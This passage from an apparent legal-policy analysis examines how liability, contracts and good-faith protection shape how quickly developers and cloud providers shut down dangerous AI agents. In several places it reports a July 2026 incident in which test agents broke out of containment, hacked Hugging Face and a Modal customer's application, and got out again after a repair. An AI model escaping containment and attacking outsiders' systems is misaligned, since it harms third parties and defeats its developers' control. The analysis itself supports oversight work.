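Weil argues that victims of AI will often fail to prove causation under negligence. A plaintiff may show that a developer skipped a safety test, yet be unable to show that the test would have changed what an opaque model later did. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof when they have strong evidence of carelessness. One of his examples concerns a delay. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), the crew of a ship found that a sailor was missing more than five hours after anyone had last seen him, and the captain chose not to attempt a rescue. Nobody could prove that a search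 would have saved him, but the appeals court held that the defendant had to pay full damages. (A ship's captain has a duty to rescue the crew, so the case doesn't help with the question of duty.)

Delay is one of the easier kinds of carelessness to connect with harm. Stopping a job ends what it is doing, however the model works internally, and time-stamped logs can show what happened during the delay. OpenAI, for example, could reconstruct what its agents did between the alert on July 19 and the first shutdowns. But such logs are hard for an outsider to get.

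Hugging Face would have a harder time showing that delay caused its harm, because the agents broke into its systems between July 11 and 13, before the slow response on July 19. It would have to point to an earlier decision, such as letting the run continue on June 27 or restarting the tests on July 7. OpenAI could reply that it intervened on July 5 and the agents still got out again three days later, so an earlier stop followed by an equally poor repair would only have postponed the attack. Hugging Face's best answer would be that the careless act was restarting after a poor repair.

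### Losses that negligence does not cover

The injured patient has the simplest claim, because negligence law compensates bodily injury. It also covers property damage and the financial losses that follow from it. Someone who loses only money usually can't recover unless a contract or another special relationship connects them with the defendant. Ramakrishnan cites *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), in which a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller. The company that had hired the ship couldn't use it during the repair, but the dry dock owed that company nothing, because the propeller belonged to someone else.

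The same objection could apply to the hospital's lost revenue. The hospital might argue that the agent damaged its property by corrupting its records, but US courts disagree on whether data counts as property for this purpose. The hospital's case is weaker if the agent only copied files.

One of Ramakrishnan's hypothetical cases closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face. A model repeatedly enters a company's database without deleting or damaging anything, and the company has to spend heavily to investigate and protect itself. He concludes that tort law currently gives the company no remedy, although the intrusion might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, if the model counted as an agent capable of breaking the law. The Act lets some victims sue, but Congress wrote it for people who break in deliberately, so a court would have to decide whose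 intention counts when a model breaks in against its developer's wishes.

An operator's expected share of the harm (q in the stop-or-wait model) can therefore be close to zero for an intrusion that costs its victims only money, even if the delay was plainly careless. If the same agent threatens patients, the operator faces a much greater risk of liability. An engineer may not know from the first alert which kind of incident it is.

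### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia* tested how far liability extends beyond the company whose name is on an AI product. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app made by a company founded by two former Google engineers. Garcia also sued Google, which had supplied the company with cloud computing and specialised chips. She alleged that Google had also supplied the technology underlying the company's model.

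In May 2025 the court let most of her claims proceed, including two against Google that matter to cloud providers. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

One claim treated Google as the maker of a component. Under the rule the court applied, a supplier can be liable if it substantially participates in integrating its component into a product and the integration makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing resources. Publishing research that others later used would not have been enough to support the claim.

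The other claim was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Neither ignoring warning signs nor providing a routine service is enough. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida found the allegations sufficient because Google's employees had studied the dangers of the earlier model and Google had fitted its cloud services to this customer's needs. The court contrasted these services with those in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court case over the Islamic State's use of social media. Twitter's services were open to the general public.

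The cloud provider in the hospital example looks more like Twitter if it rents standard machines to anyone with a credit card. It is less clear whether the telephone call gives it actual knowledge. The court discussed an earlier case in which a bank's fraud investigator looked into a customer's accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was happening. That supported a claim that the bank knew about the customer's fraud, whereas banks that only overlooked suspicious activity have escaped liability. A provider that investigates the hospital's report and then hesitates is therefore more exposed to this claim than one that never investigates, so the incentive to investigate has to come from ordinary negligence law.

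The finding on Google's knowledge was also provisional. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, pointed out that the judge could not yet consider what Google or Character Technologies had done to fix the problems. Evidence of such fixes could have changed the result before trial.

Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google before trial, according to a court filing of January 7, 2026 that Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms were not available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. The 2025 ruling may still influence settlements, though it does not bind other courts and no appeals court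 reviewed the theories against Google. Sayidali warns that a supplier in a close partnership, such as the one between OpenAI and Microsoft, could face similar claims if the two companies design and integrate their systems together.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Victims may struggle to prove what a developer did wrong without access to its records. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let a case go to the jury whenever a model has clearly malfunctioned, even if the victim has no other evidence of carelessness. One possible definition of a malfunction is behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. The proposal extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Under that rule, if a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, the jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless.

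Victims would need experts, many of whom have worked for the leading AI companies, own shares in them or depend on them for access to their models. The proposal would let some victims proceed without an expert.

It could also make companies act faster, though Ramakrishnan doesn't present it as a rule about shutdowns. In an ordinary claim over delay, the victim has to show when a reasonable operator would have stopped the agent. If the jury instead infers that the developer was careless to deploy the agent at all, the developer is responsible for the harm from midnight onward. Its liability then grows with every hour the agent runs, much as it would under strict liability. But the inference isn't automatic, and the developer can still persuade the jury that it took reasonable care.

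The doctrine would not by itself help a victim who lost only money. Ramakrishnan therefore also wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that commit fraud or other serious wrongs. He relies partly on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let investors sue a bank for failing to supervise an employee who had defrauded them. The bank knew or should have known that this employee was a risk. A dissenting judge objected that this was a textbook case of purely economic loss.

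Other judges may well share that objection, since a duty to prevent financial harm can expose a company to claims from an almost unlimited number of people. The idea of a malfunction is also hard to apply to safety tests. In July, OpenAI's models did the kind of hacking that the test called for, but against the wrong computers. A jury might think that breaking into a stranger's servers is obviously a malfunction, or that the containment failed and the model worked as intended. The developer could have been careless either way, but the victim might again have to prove how.

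Ramakrishnan suggests a narrower duty for cloud providers and other suppliers, who might be liable only for gross negligence or recklessness. His example is a provider that keeps supplying computing despite strong evidence that a customer's model regularly causes people to be wrongly detained. The provider in the hospital example has only one telephone call as evidence, so under this standard it could avoid liability if it was slow but not reckless.

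He also thinks that no version of tort law is enough on its own, because the prospect of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing harm. To counter this, legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to discover and disclose an incident. They could also penalise one that caused a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used. Under the second rule, OpenAI's 35-second off-switch could become a benchmark for its rivals. Ramakrishnan concludes that, even with these changes, governments must require developers to investigate and reduce the risks before anyone gets hurt.

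### Porcaro's proposal for hosts and users

Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, would go further. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), he proposes that courts treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, which can injure people even when everyone is careful. US law imposes strict liability for such activities. A model's hosting provider and its user would be jointly liable for the harm, so a victim could collect the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost. Judges and juries would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes every few months.

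In the hospital example, the cloud provider would owe damages from midnight, an hour before anyone telephoned. Liability for that hour might lead the provider to install better detection, vet its customers or charge more for dangerous work, though it couldn't make the provider respond to a call before receiving it. Each minute the provider saved after 1 a.m. would also reduce the damages it owed.

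Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally required a risk of physical harm, so it is uncertain whether it would cover data theft. The Restatement also excludes activities in common use, and more than a billion people use AI. A court could avoid this exclusion by defining the activity narrowly. Testing how well a model can attack computers when its safeguards are reduced is rare and plainly dangerous, unlike asking a chatbot for a recipe.

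The treatment of hosts is harder to defend. A host facing unlimited liability for activity it usually can't observe might refuse whole categories of customers or suspend accounts based on an anonymous complaint. It would have less reason to do so if it could recover the damages from the user, but a small user may be unable to pay.

Ramakrishnan objects to broad strict liability for AI because developers don't capture all the benefits their models bring to other people. If they had to pay for all the harm, they might withhold models that do more good than harm. He adds that strict liability could reward companies for making harm untraceable. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download keeps no record of how people use it, so a victim may never prove which model was behind an attack. A jury can at least hold that risky choice against the developer in a negligence case, but carelessness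 is formally irrelevant under strict liability.

A narrower version of Porcaro's proposal would suit shutdowns better. Developers that run dangerous tests on their own models could be strictly liable, while hosts would be liable if they acted too slowly after a credible warning.

### Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in difficult technical cases they can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

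The directive gives some weight to what a developer does after release. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a safety update, provided the cause remains under its control. So a developer that could fix or withdraw a hosted model but lets it go on injuring people can't rely on the model having been safe when it was released.

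But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes don't count. The injured patient could sue if the agent was a defective product under the directive, but the hospital or a company such as Hugging Face could not. The directive probably wouldn't cover an experimental model that a developer runs only in its own laboratory in California, because nobody has put it on the market or into service in Europe.

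Ordinary hosting probably also falls outside the directive, which doesn't cover services as such. It does cover a digital service that a product needs in order to work, if the manufacturer controls how the service is connected to the product. A cloud provider that runs a chatbot's model might fit that description, but it would be liable as the maker of a component only if its service were defective and made the chatbot defective. A server that correctly runs a dangerous program is not obviously defective. European courts will have to decide the borderline cases.

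A second measure, the AI Liability Directive proposed by the European Commission in 2022, would have made it easier to sue for carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A hospital suing a slow cloud provider in Europe must therefore rely mainly on national law.

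The provider may also invoke the EU's Digital Services Act, which protects hosts from liability for information that customers store with them. A host that learns of illegal activity keeps this protection only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or disable access to it. Legislators wrote the rule with content such as pirated films in mind, and it is unclear how far it covers a running agent. If courts do extend it to agents, the provider could lose its protection by waiting after the hospital's telephone call, although the hospital would still need a valid claim under national law.

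### Bills that would widen or limit liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let victims sue AI developers under a federal law modelled on product liability. Congress had not regulated AI by mid-November 2026, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. Unless the bill passes first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The Democrats who won control of the next Congress have stressed the need to regulate AI, so a similar bill may return.

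Product liability might have only a modest effect on emergency shutdowns. It covers things that companies sell or distribute, so, as Ramakrishnan points out, it misses harm from models that a developer uses only internally. Those would include the research model behind most of the July attack.

Illinois's SB 3444, as introduced in 2026, would limit liability instead. It would protect the developer of a very large model from claims over the worst disasters, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, if the developer had published its safety documents and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely slow would owe nothing, but one that knew people were in danger and chose to wait could still be liable. The bill would therefore give developers another reason to avoid finding out about danger. A careless developer could also,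 in principle, owe less for causing more harm, since it might owe $900 million for damage just below the threshold and nothing for damage above it.

Some states have made it easier to sue over particular products. Ramakrishnan lists a California law that allows suits over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and similar proposals in Michigan and Florida. These laws and proposals may make chatbot companies act faster when a user is in danger, but they don't help a stranger whose computers an AI agent has attacked.

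### Court orders to stop

The claims discussed so far seek damages, which a court awards after the harm. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, and can punish a company that disobeys. A court can issue an injunction before any harm occurs, and no victim has to prove the size of a loss.

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want an injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek injunctions and the return of money but not damages, so even a complete victory would not compensate Hugging Face or anyone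 else.

To sue under that law, a plaintiff must have lost money or property. According to Boston 25 News, the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. But the companies can still dispute whether their conduct was unlawful and whether a judge should decide how fast an industry develops.

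Governments have asked for narrower orders. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and in October eight states sued the company, seeking financial penalties and limits on self-improving AI, according to the Hindustan Times article *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

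A freeze on more capable models might reduce the number of emergencies, but it would not speed up the response to an emergency involving a current model. Asking for an injunction during an attack would usually take too long. Even a temporary restraining order, the quickest kind, requires a lawyer, a judge and some evidence of who is responsible, which Hugging Face lacked during the July attack.

An injunction could speed up later shutdowns if it required a company to monitor its agents and stop them within a fixed time after a serious alert. A judge could then punish the company for missing that deadline even if nobody had been hurt.

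## Paying for a needless shutdown: contracts and good-faith protection

If an operator cuts off a customer and the alarm turns out to be false, the customer may sue over the interruption. An operator that fears this claim more than claims from victims of a late shutdown has a reason to wait.

In the base example of the stop-or-wait model, the operator loses $5 million by stopping and expects to pay $25 million if it ignores a real emergency. It therefore stops once p, the chance that the emergency is real, passes 20%. If it would also owe customers $10 million if it stops for a false alarm, it gains from stopping only when 25p exceeds 5 + 10(1 − p), in millions of dollars, so p must exceed 15/35, or about 43%. If p starts at 1% and doubles every hour, the operator stops 1.1 hours later than before, which costs the victims another $11 million.

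| Share of victims' harm the operator expects to pay | What it owes customers for stopping | Operator's threshold for p | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nothing | 20% | 4.3 hours |
| 5% | $10 million if the alarm is false | 43% | 5.4 hours |
| 10% | $10 million if the alarm is false | 25% | 4.6 hours |
| 5% | $10 million in every case | 60% | 5.9 hours |

Liability to customers for false alarms can cancel out the effect of liability to victims. If legislators doubled what the operator expects to pay victims but also let customers claim $10 million for false alarms, the operator would shut down slightly later than before either change. The last row fits a wide shutdown, such as a landlord cutting power to a whole hall, where tenants who did nothing wrong may have a claim even if the emergency was real.

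The $10 million is invented, and the real figure depends on whose work the operator stops. A developer that halts its own research job owes customers nothing, so OpenAI had no customer claims to fear when it hesitated over its test runs in July 2026. The problem mainly affects cloud providers, landlords and developers that sell access to their models.

### When a cloud provider may suspend a customer

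A cloud provider that suspends a customer breaks its contract only if it had no right to do so. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives itself a broader right to suspend in its standard terms (AWS, 2026) than Microsoft and Google Cloud do in theirs, or CoreWeave does in its *Terms of Service* (2022).

| Provider | Main grounds that could cover an attack on outsiders | Notice before suspension | Is danger to outsiders enough? |
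|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | A security risk to the service or any third party | AWS can suspend as soon as it sends notice | Yes |
| Microsoft | A breach of its acceptable-use policy, which forbids breaking into or disrupting any network | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act immediately | Only if the danger comes from a breach of the policy |
| Google Cloud, mid-2025 terms | A breach of its acceptable-use policy; a threat to its service or other customers; a suspected intrusion | 24 hours to correct a breach of the policy; none on the other grounds | Not listed as a ground |
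| CoreWeave | A breach of its terms, which include an acceptable-use policy | None for a material breach by a customer with reserved computing | Not listed as a ground |

AWS can send its notice by email, and the notice takes effect when AWS sends it. In the earlier example of an agent attacking a hospital, AWS could therefore check the hospital's report, email the customer and stop the machine within a minute.

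Google's terms were less clear. They had a 24-hour rule but also allowed immediate suspension for breaking any of a list of restrictions, one of which banned violating the acceptable-use policy. Google could probably have skipped the 24 hours, but an engineer reading the contract at 1 a.m. might not have noticed. On a help page, Google warned customers more plainly that a violation creating an emergency security issue could lead to suspension without notice. According to Google Cloud's change log, an October 2025 revision extended the suspension section to the Workspace office software. A September 2026 update let Google suspend some customers who seemed unlikely to pay, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks contract changes.

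The wording of a suspension clause matters most when the customer has done nothing wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal. A provider that can suspend only for misconduct might have to argue about whether that customer had broken any rule. AWS avoids this dispute by making customers responsible for everything done through their accounts, even without their permission. Google's clause on suspected intrusions covers the same situation.

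All four providers have a right to suspend but no duty to do so. AWS only has to "reasonably determine" that there is a risk, so it doesn't break the contract if it suspends on good grounds but turns out to be wrong.

### Service credits, damages and caps

When a cloud service is down for longer than the provider promised, customers usually receive a service credit, a discount on later bills. Under AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* (2022), a customer that has spread its work across several sites gets a credit of 10% of its monthly bill for the affected region for an outage of up to 7.2 hours in a 30-day month, 30% for one of up to 36 hours, and 100% for a longer one. CoreWeave limits its credits to half of the month's bill.

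AWS pays no credit to a customer it suspends as its contract allows, but this exclusion covers only that customer. If AWS took a whole cluster offline to stop one customer, the others could still claim credits unless another exclusion applied.

A customer suspended without good grounds could sue for breach of contract and, under ordinary contract law, recover foreseeable losses. These include lost profits and could far exceed any credit. Standard cloud terms remove most of this claim. AWS, Google Cloud and CoreWeave exclude lost profits or indirect losses and cap the rest at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Microsoft's 2019 subscription agreement has a similar cap and expressly excludes losses from business interruption.

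These limits have exceptions. For customers in the European Union, AWS accepts unlimited liability for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Since a shutdown is always deliberate, a European customer might argue that a shutdown with no basis in the contract was wilful misconduct. Large customers can also negotiate their own terms. A developer renting billions of dollars' worth of chips may insist on better compensation than a small business gets, so $10 million for a false alarm is more plausible in such a contract.

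The same contracts can also reduce what a provider pays for harm caused by waiting. AWS customers promise to reimburse it for claims that outsiders bring over their use of the service. If a provider in the base example expected to recover four-fifths of any damages from customers, its share of the harm would fall from 5% to 1%. It would then have no financial reason to stop until it was certain the emergency was real. The provider might recover less, however, because US courts often read such promises narrowly when a company wants reimbursement for its own carelessness, and a small customer may be unable to pay.

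### The Railway suspension

On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway without warning. Railway, which hosts software for about 3 million users, said the suspension was a mistake and part of an automated action that affected many accounts (Khanduri and De Arkland, *Incident Report*, 2026). TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports that suspicious activity preceded the suspension, but Google had not publicly explained its reasons when InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) appeared.

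Google restored access to the account within 20 minutes of the first failures, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Engineers had to bring back the disks, the computers and the network connections separately. Programs that Railway ran on other companies' machines also became unreachable, because the system that directed traffic to them ran on Google's. Railway's customers could not retrieve their backups while its control panel was down.

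Railway was spending $2 million a month with Google, according to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again* (2026). On AWS's credit scale, a customer spending that much would receive a credit of about $600,000 for an eight-hour outage. If Railway had spent at that rate all year, a cap of 12 months' fees would limit damages to about $24 million, but under Google's standard terms Railway could not claim lost revenue at all.

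Google stood to lose more from Railway's reaction than from a credit. Railway decided to use Google only as a backup, and InfoQ quotes one of Railway's customers who had moved to Microsoft's cloud the day before. Legal protection can't make customers stay with a provider they no longer trust, so even an operator that can't be sued has some reason to avoid false alarms.

### Models for good-faith protection

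Good-faith protection shields an operator from suits over a shutdown that it honestly and reasonably believed was needed. In the base example, it would remove the $10 million for false alarms and lower the threshold from 43% back to 20%. It would help a landlord whose other tenants can sue after a power cut, or a provider with a large negotiated contract, more than a cloud provider whose standard terms already exclude most claims.

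US copyright law shows how legislators could encourage prompt action while protecting those who act mistakenly in good faith. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website host can avoid paying damages for a film that a user uploaded illegally if it removes the film promptly after a proper complaint and meets certain other conditions. The Act also protects the host from suits over a removal made in good faith, even if the upload turns out to have been legal. The host must tell the user about the removal and, if the user objects, generally has to restore the material 10 to 14 business days later unless the complainant goes to court. Anyone who knowingly makes a false complaint can owe damages.

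Companies adapt their conduct to keep this protection. Google Cloud, for example, closes the accounts of repeat infringers. In the hospital example, a similar rule would give the cloud provider a reason to act on the hospital's phone call and would protect the provider if the caller was mistaken. But a business can't stay offline for 10 business days, and automatic restoration would be dangerous. A pirated film restored by mistake stays online a little longer, whereas an attacking agent would resume its attack. A rule for AI would need someone to review the evidence within hours.

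The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 barred suits against companies for monitoring their networks for threats and sharing warnings, provided they followed the Act's rules. The Act also authorised companies to defend their own networks, but it did not bar suits over those defensive measures, and it created no duty to act on a warning. A similar law for AI would protect operators from suits for watching for dangerous agents and warning each other, but not for stopping the agents. Congress let the Act lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it temporarily, so companies also have to consider whether such protection will last.

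A third US law, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, has protected companies that block harmful software. In 2009 a federal appeals court applied it to the antivirus company Kaspersky, which had blocked programs from the company Zango. Ten years later the same court refused to extend the protection to blocking a competitor's program for anticompetitive reasons. Good-faith protection for AI shutdowns would need a similar limit, because the largest cloud providers sell AI models and also host their rivals.

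### Customers with real losses

The main objection to good-faith protection is that an operator could ignore what a shutdown does to its customers. If a hospital's records or a water company's control software run on the suspended machines, people may get hurt. Microsoft already puts this risk on its customers. Its terms require them to design their systems so that an interruption doesn't make people unsafe, and to cover any claims against Microsoft if they use the service where a failure could kill or injure someone. Small clinics may be less likely than large hospitals to have a working backup.

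Whether protection would produce too many shutdowns depends on what the operator stands to lose. Suppose a shutdown in the base example costs customers $10 million whether or not the alarm is false. The total cost to society is then $15 million, and society gains from stopping once p exceeds 3%. The protected operator still waits until p reaches 20%, because it expects to pay little of the victims' harm. Protection would make it stop too early only if it expected to pay more than a third of that harm.

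When the customer is small, however, good-faith protection can make a provider too quick to suspend service. Suppose a suspension costs the provider $5,000 in fees and the customer $1 million, and the customer's agent might do $10 million of harm, of which the provider expects to pay 5%. Society gains from the suspension only if the probability of that harm exceeds about 10%, but a provider protected from paying for the customer's losses would suspend at 1%. Websites that host user uploads also lose little by removing one, and they have removed some lawful material over copyright concerns.

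A reasonableness test would help. The provider would keep its protection only if a competent operator with the same information and time might have done the same, so acting honestly would not be enough. The test is harder to apply to an automated suspension like Railway's, since nobody formed a belief about that customer. A court could instead ask whether the company had tested the system, how often it was wrong, and how quickly a person reviewed its decisions.

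Operators can also reduce customers' losses by starting with a smaller measure. A cloud provider could block a machine's traffic to the hospital's network, then cut its internet access, and stop it only if that failed. Crusoe, another AI cloud provider, defines suspension in its terms to include limiting access to part of a service, and Microsoft promises to suspend no more than is reasonably necessary. By contrast, when Google suspends a whole project, it shuts down its workloads and locks users out, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. A rule should require only the narrowest measure the operator could identify in the time it had, because a court looking back will nearly always find a narrower one.

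Even a reasonable, narrow shutdown can ruin an innocent customer. There is a good case for compensating that customer from public funds, because the public benefits when operators are willing to stop dangerous systems. A public fund would pay the customer without making the operator hesitate to shut a system down. However, it could give customers less reason to keep backups, so it might cover only part of the loss and exclude customers whose own carelessness prompted the shutdown. An amendment proposed in the UK would let the High Court award compensation. Customers may also be able to insure against shutdown losses.

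### Designing a contractual duty to stop

Good-faith protection makes stopping cheaper but doesn't oblige anyone to stop. Companies could create that obligation by contract. AWS already requires its customers to suspend a user immediately if they learn the user has broken the rules. A clause from CoreWeave's negotiated contracts, collected in Law Insider's *Common use of Account Usage Clause in Contracts*, asks customers only for "commercially reasonable efforts" within a "commercially reasonable time," which a customer could dispute for hours. In both cases the customer makes the promise to the provider, and the provider's standard terms contain no matching promise to suspend customers who endanger others.

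A stronger clause would begin with a trigger that both companies can recognise. This could be a victim's verified report identifying the attacking machine, or a severe alert that responders haven't shown to be false after 30 minutes, as in OpenAI's internal rule. "An emergency" is too vague, because people would argue about whether one existed.

The contract should name the person on duty who decides whether to shut down, and let either company order a stop without the other's consent. It should set a separate time limit for each step, such as 15 minutes to cut a machine's internet access after a trigger and 30 minutes to stop the job. A single limit for the complete shutdown would tempt the operator to put off acting until the deadline.

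Regular drills would show whether the company can meet those limits. A drill might have revealed the fault that stopped OpenAI's automatic shutdown from working in September 2026. The companies should practise restarting too, because a customer that can recover in 20 minutes loses much less from a false alarm than one that needs eight hours.

The contract could also set the damages for a late shutdown in advance. In the base example, the operator expects to pay victims $500,000 for each hour that a real emergency continues. Agreed damages of another $500,000 for each hour past the deadline would double that cost. Because the operator promised to respond to the trigger, it would owe the agreed damages even if the alarm proved false, so it could not avoid them by waiting in the hope of a false alarm.

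US courts enforce damages agreed in a contract only if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss from the breach, not if they are a penalty. This is a problem for a shutdown clause because most of the harm falls on outsiders, and the company entitled to the money may have lost little. The parties would have to tie the sum to that company's own losses, such as legal claims and the cost of investigating. English courts are more flexible. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, they have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to the company's legitimate interest in having the promise kept, and a developer has a legitimate interest in its agents not attacking outsiders.

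A developer could pass the duty down to the companies that run its systems. It would require its cloud provider to stop a job on request, and the provider would require its landlord to cut power to particular racks if the software controls failed. The landlord could then act quickly without judging whether the emergency was real. Each company's deadline would need to be shorter than that of the company above it. Each would also need a secure way to check where an instruction came from, because a forged shutdown order would be an effective attack.

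This arrangement is weak because the companies may prefer not to enforce it. A developer that wants its training run to continue is unlikely to sue its cloud provider for failing to stop it. The companies can also agree to relax the deadline or forgive a breach.

### When outside victims can enforce the duty

People who are not parties to a contract usually can't enforce it, even if they would have benefited from it. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had a contract with a city to supply its fire hydrants. When a building caught fire, the company was told but failed to provide enough pressure, and the fire spread to the plaintiff's warehouse and destroyed it. New York's highest court held that the warehouse owner could not sue, fearing that a company supplying a whole city would otherwise face almost unlimited claims. A cloud provider that promised a developer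 to stop dangerous agents could make the same argument against the hospital.

US courts let people outside a contract sue under it when the parties intended to give them that right. AWS and Google Cloud rule this out in their standard terms, with narrow exceptions. In England, a 1999 statute lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term is meant to benefit a group the contract identifies and the parties did not intend to prevent enforcement. A shutdown clause could therefore name "anyone whose computers the system attacks" as a beneficiary. The provider could limit its exposure by insisting on a maximum payment for each incident.

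A victim may also be able to use the contract in a negligence case. Many US courts hold that a party that agrees to perform another's safety duty must take reasonable care, and owes damages to outsiders who are physically hurt if it doesn't. A developer already owes outsiders a duty to control the agents it launches. If its cloud provider agreed to carry out emergency shutdowns and then ignored the call at 1 a.m., the patient injured at 4 a.m. would have a much better claim against the provider than without that promise. This rule probably wouldn't cover the hospital's financial losses. A cautious provider might refuse to make the promise unless customers or regulators insisted.

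## Harm larger than the operator can pay

Even a victim with a strong claim can't collect more than the operator owns. An operator is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order. Such an operator has less reason to shut down a dangerous system, because it wouldn't pay for any harm beyond what its assets could cover.

When a company goes bankrupt, its victims share whatever assets are left. After claims over opioid addiction bankrupted Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, a court approved a plan under which some people with an addiction linked to a Purdue prescription might have received only $3,500, according to *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*.

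### Shavell's judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how limited assets change people's behaviour. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so he takes no more care than if the harm were $30,000. He also takes up risky activities too readily. In Shavell's example, an electric utility worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on safety.

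Limited assets weaken a company's incentive to take care less under negligence than under strict liability, because even a company that could pay for only part of a disaster may still take proper care to avoid owing anything. But Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that negligence can lose this advantage if a careless company pays only for the harm its carelessness caused, because an operator then saves less by shutting down its AI on time.

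### How limited assets delay a shutdown

In the base example, an agent would do $500 million of harm if nobody stopped it, a shutdown costs $5 million, and the operator expects to pay 5% of the harm. Suppose the 5% comes from a one-in-20 chance of having to pay for all the harm. An operator with $200 million can't lose more than that, so ignoring a real emergency costs it 5% of $200 million on average, or $10 million instead of $25 million. It therefore shuts the agent down only when the chance that the emergency is real passes 50% (5/10), instead of 20% (5/25).

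| Operator's assets | Expected cost of ignoring a real emergency | Operator's threshold for p | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million or more | $25 million | 20% | 4.3 hours |
| $200 million | $10 million | 50% | 5.6 hours |
| $125 million | $6.25 million | 80% | 6.3 hours |
| Less than $100 million | Less than $5 million | Above 100% | Never stops |

The table leaves out the harm the agent does while the operator is deciding. At $10 million an hour, the harm reaches $200 million after 20 hours. Each further hour costs the victims another $10 million and the operator nothing. Weil makes the same point about catastrophes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, arguing that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

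The operator loses its financial reason to shut the agent down well before the 20 hours are up. After 10 hours it could already owe $100 million, so it has only another $100 million to lose. A 5% chance of losing that is an expected loss of $5 million, the same as the cost of a shutdown. If the operator first hears of the attack after the 10-hour mark, it saves money by letting the agent run, even if it is certain that the emergency is real and that the agent will do up to $400 million more harm.

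De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2005) found in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* that the effect of limited assets depends on whether a company can make an accident less likely or only less severe. A shutdown mostly makes harm less severe, so it saves the operator money only while the operator could still pay for the total harm.

### Which operators could run out of money

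Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each earn tens of billions of dollars in profit a year and could pay the whole $500 million, so limited assets would not slow their response to an emergency of that size. The harm from a far larger disaster could still exceed what they own. US regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, which puts the cost of a million deaths at about $10 trillion. Courts tend to use lower figures, but no company could pay even a large fraction of $10 trillion.

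A developer's market value can overstate what it could pay. If its model caused a catastrophe, a developer worth $500 billion could have much less to pay with a week later, because investors value it mainly for its future sales and customers might leave long before any victim collected.

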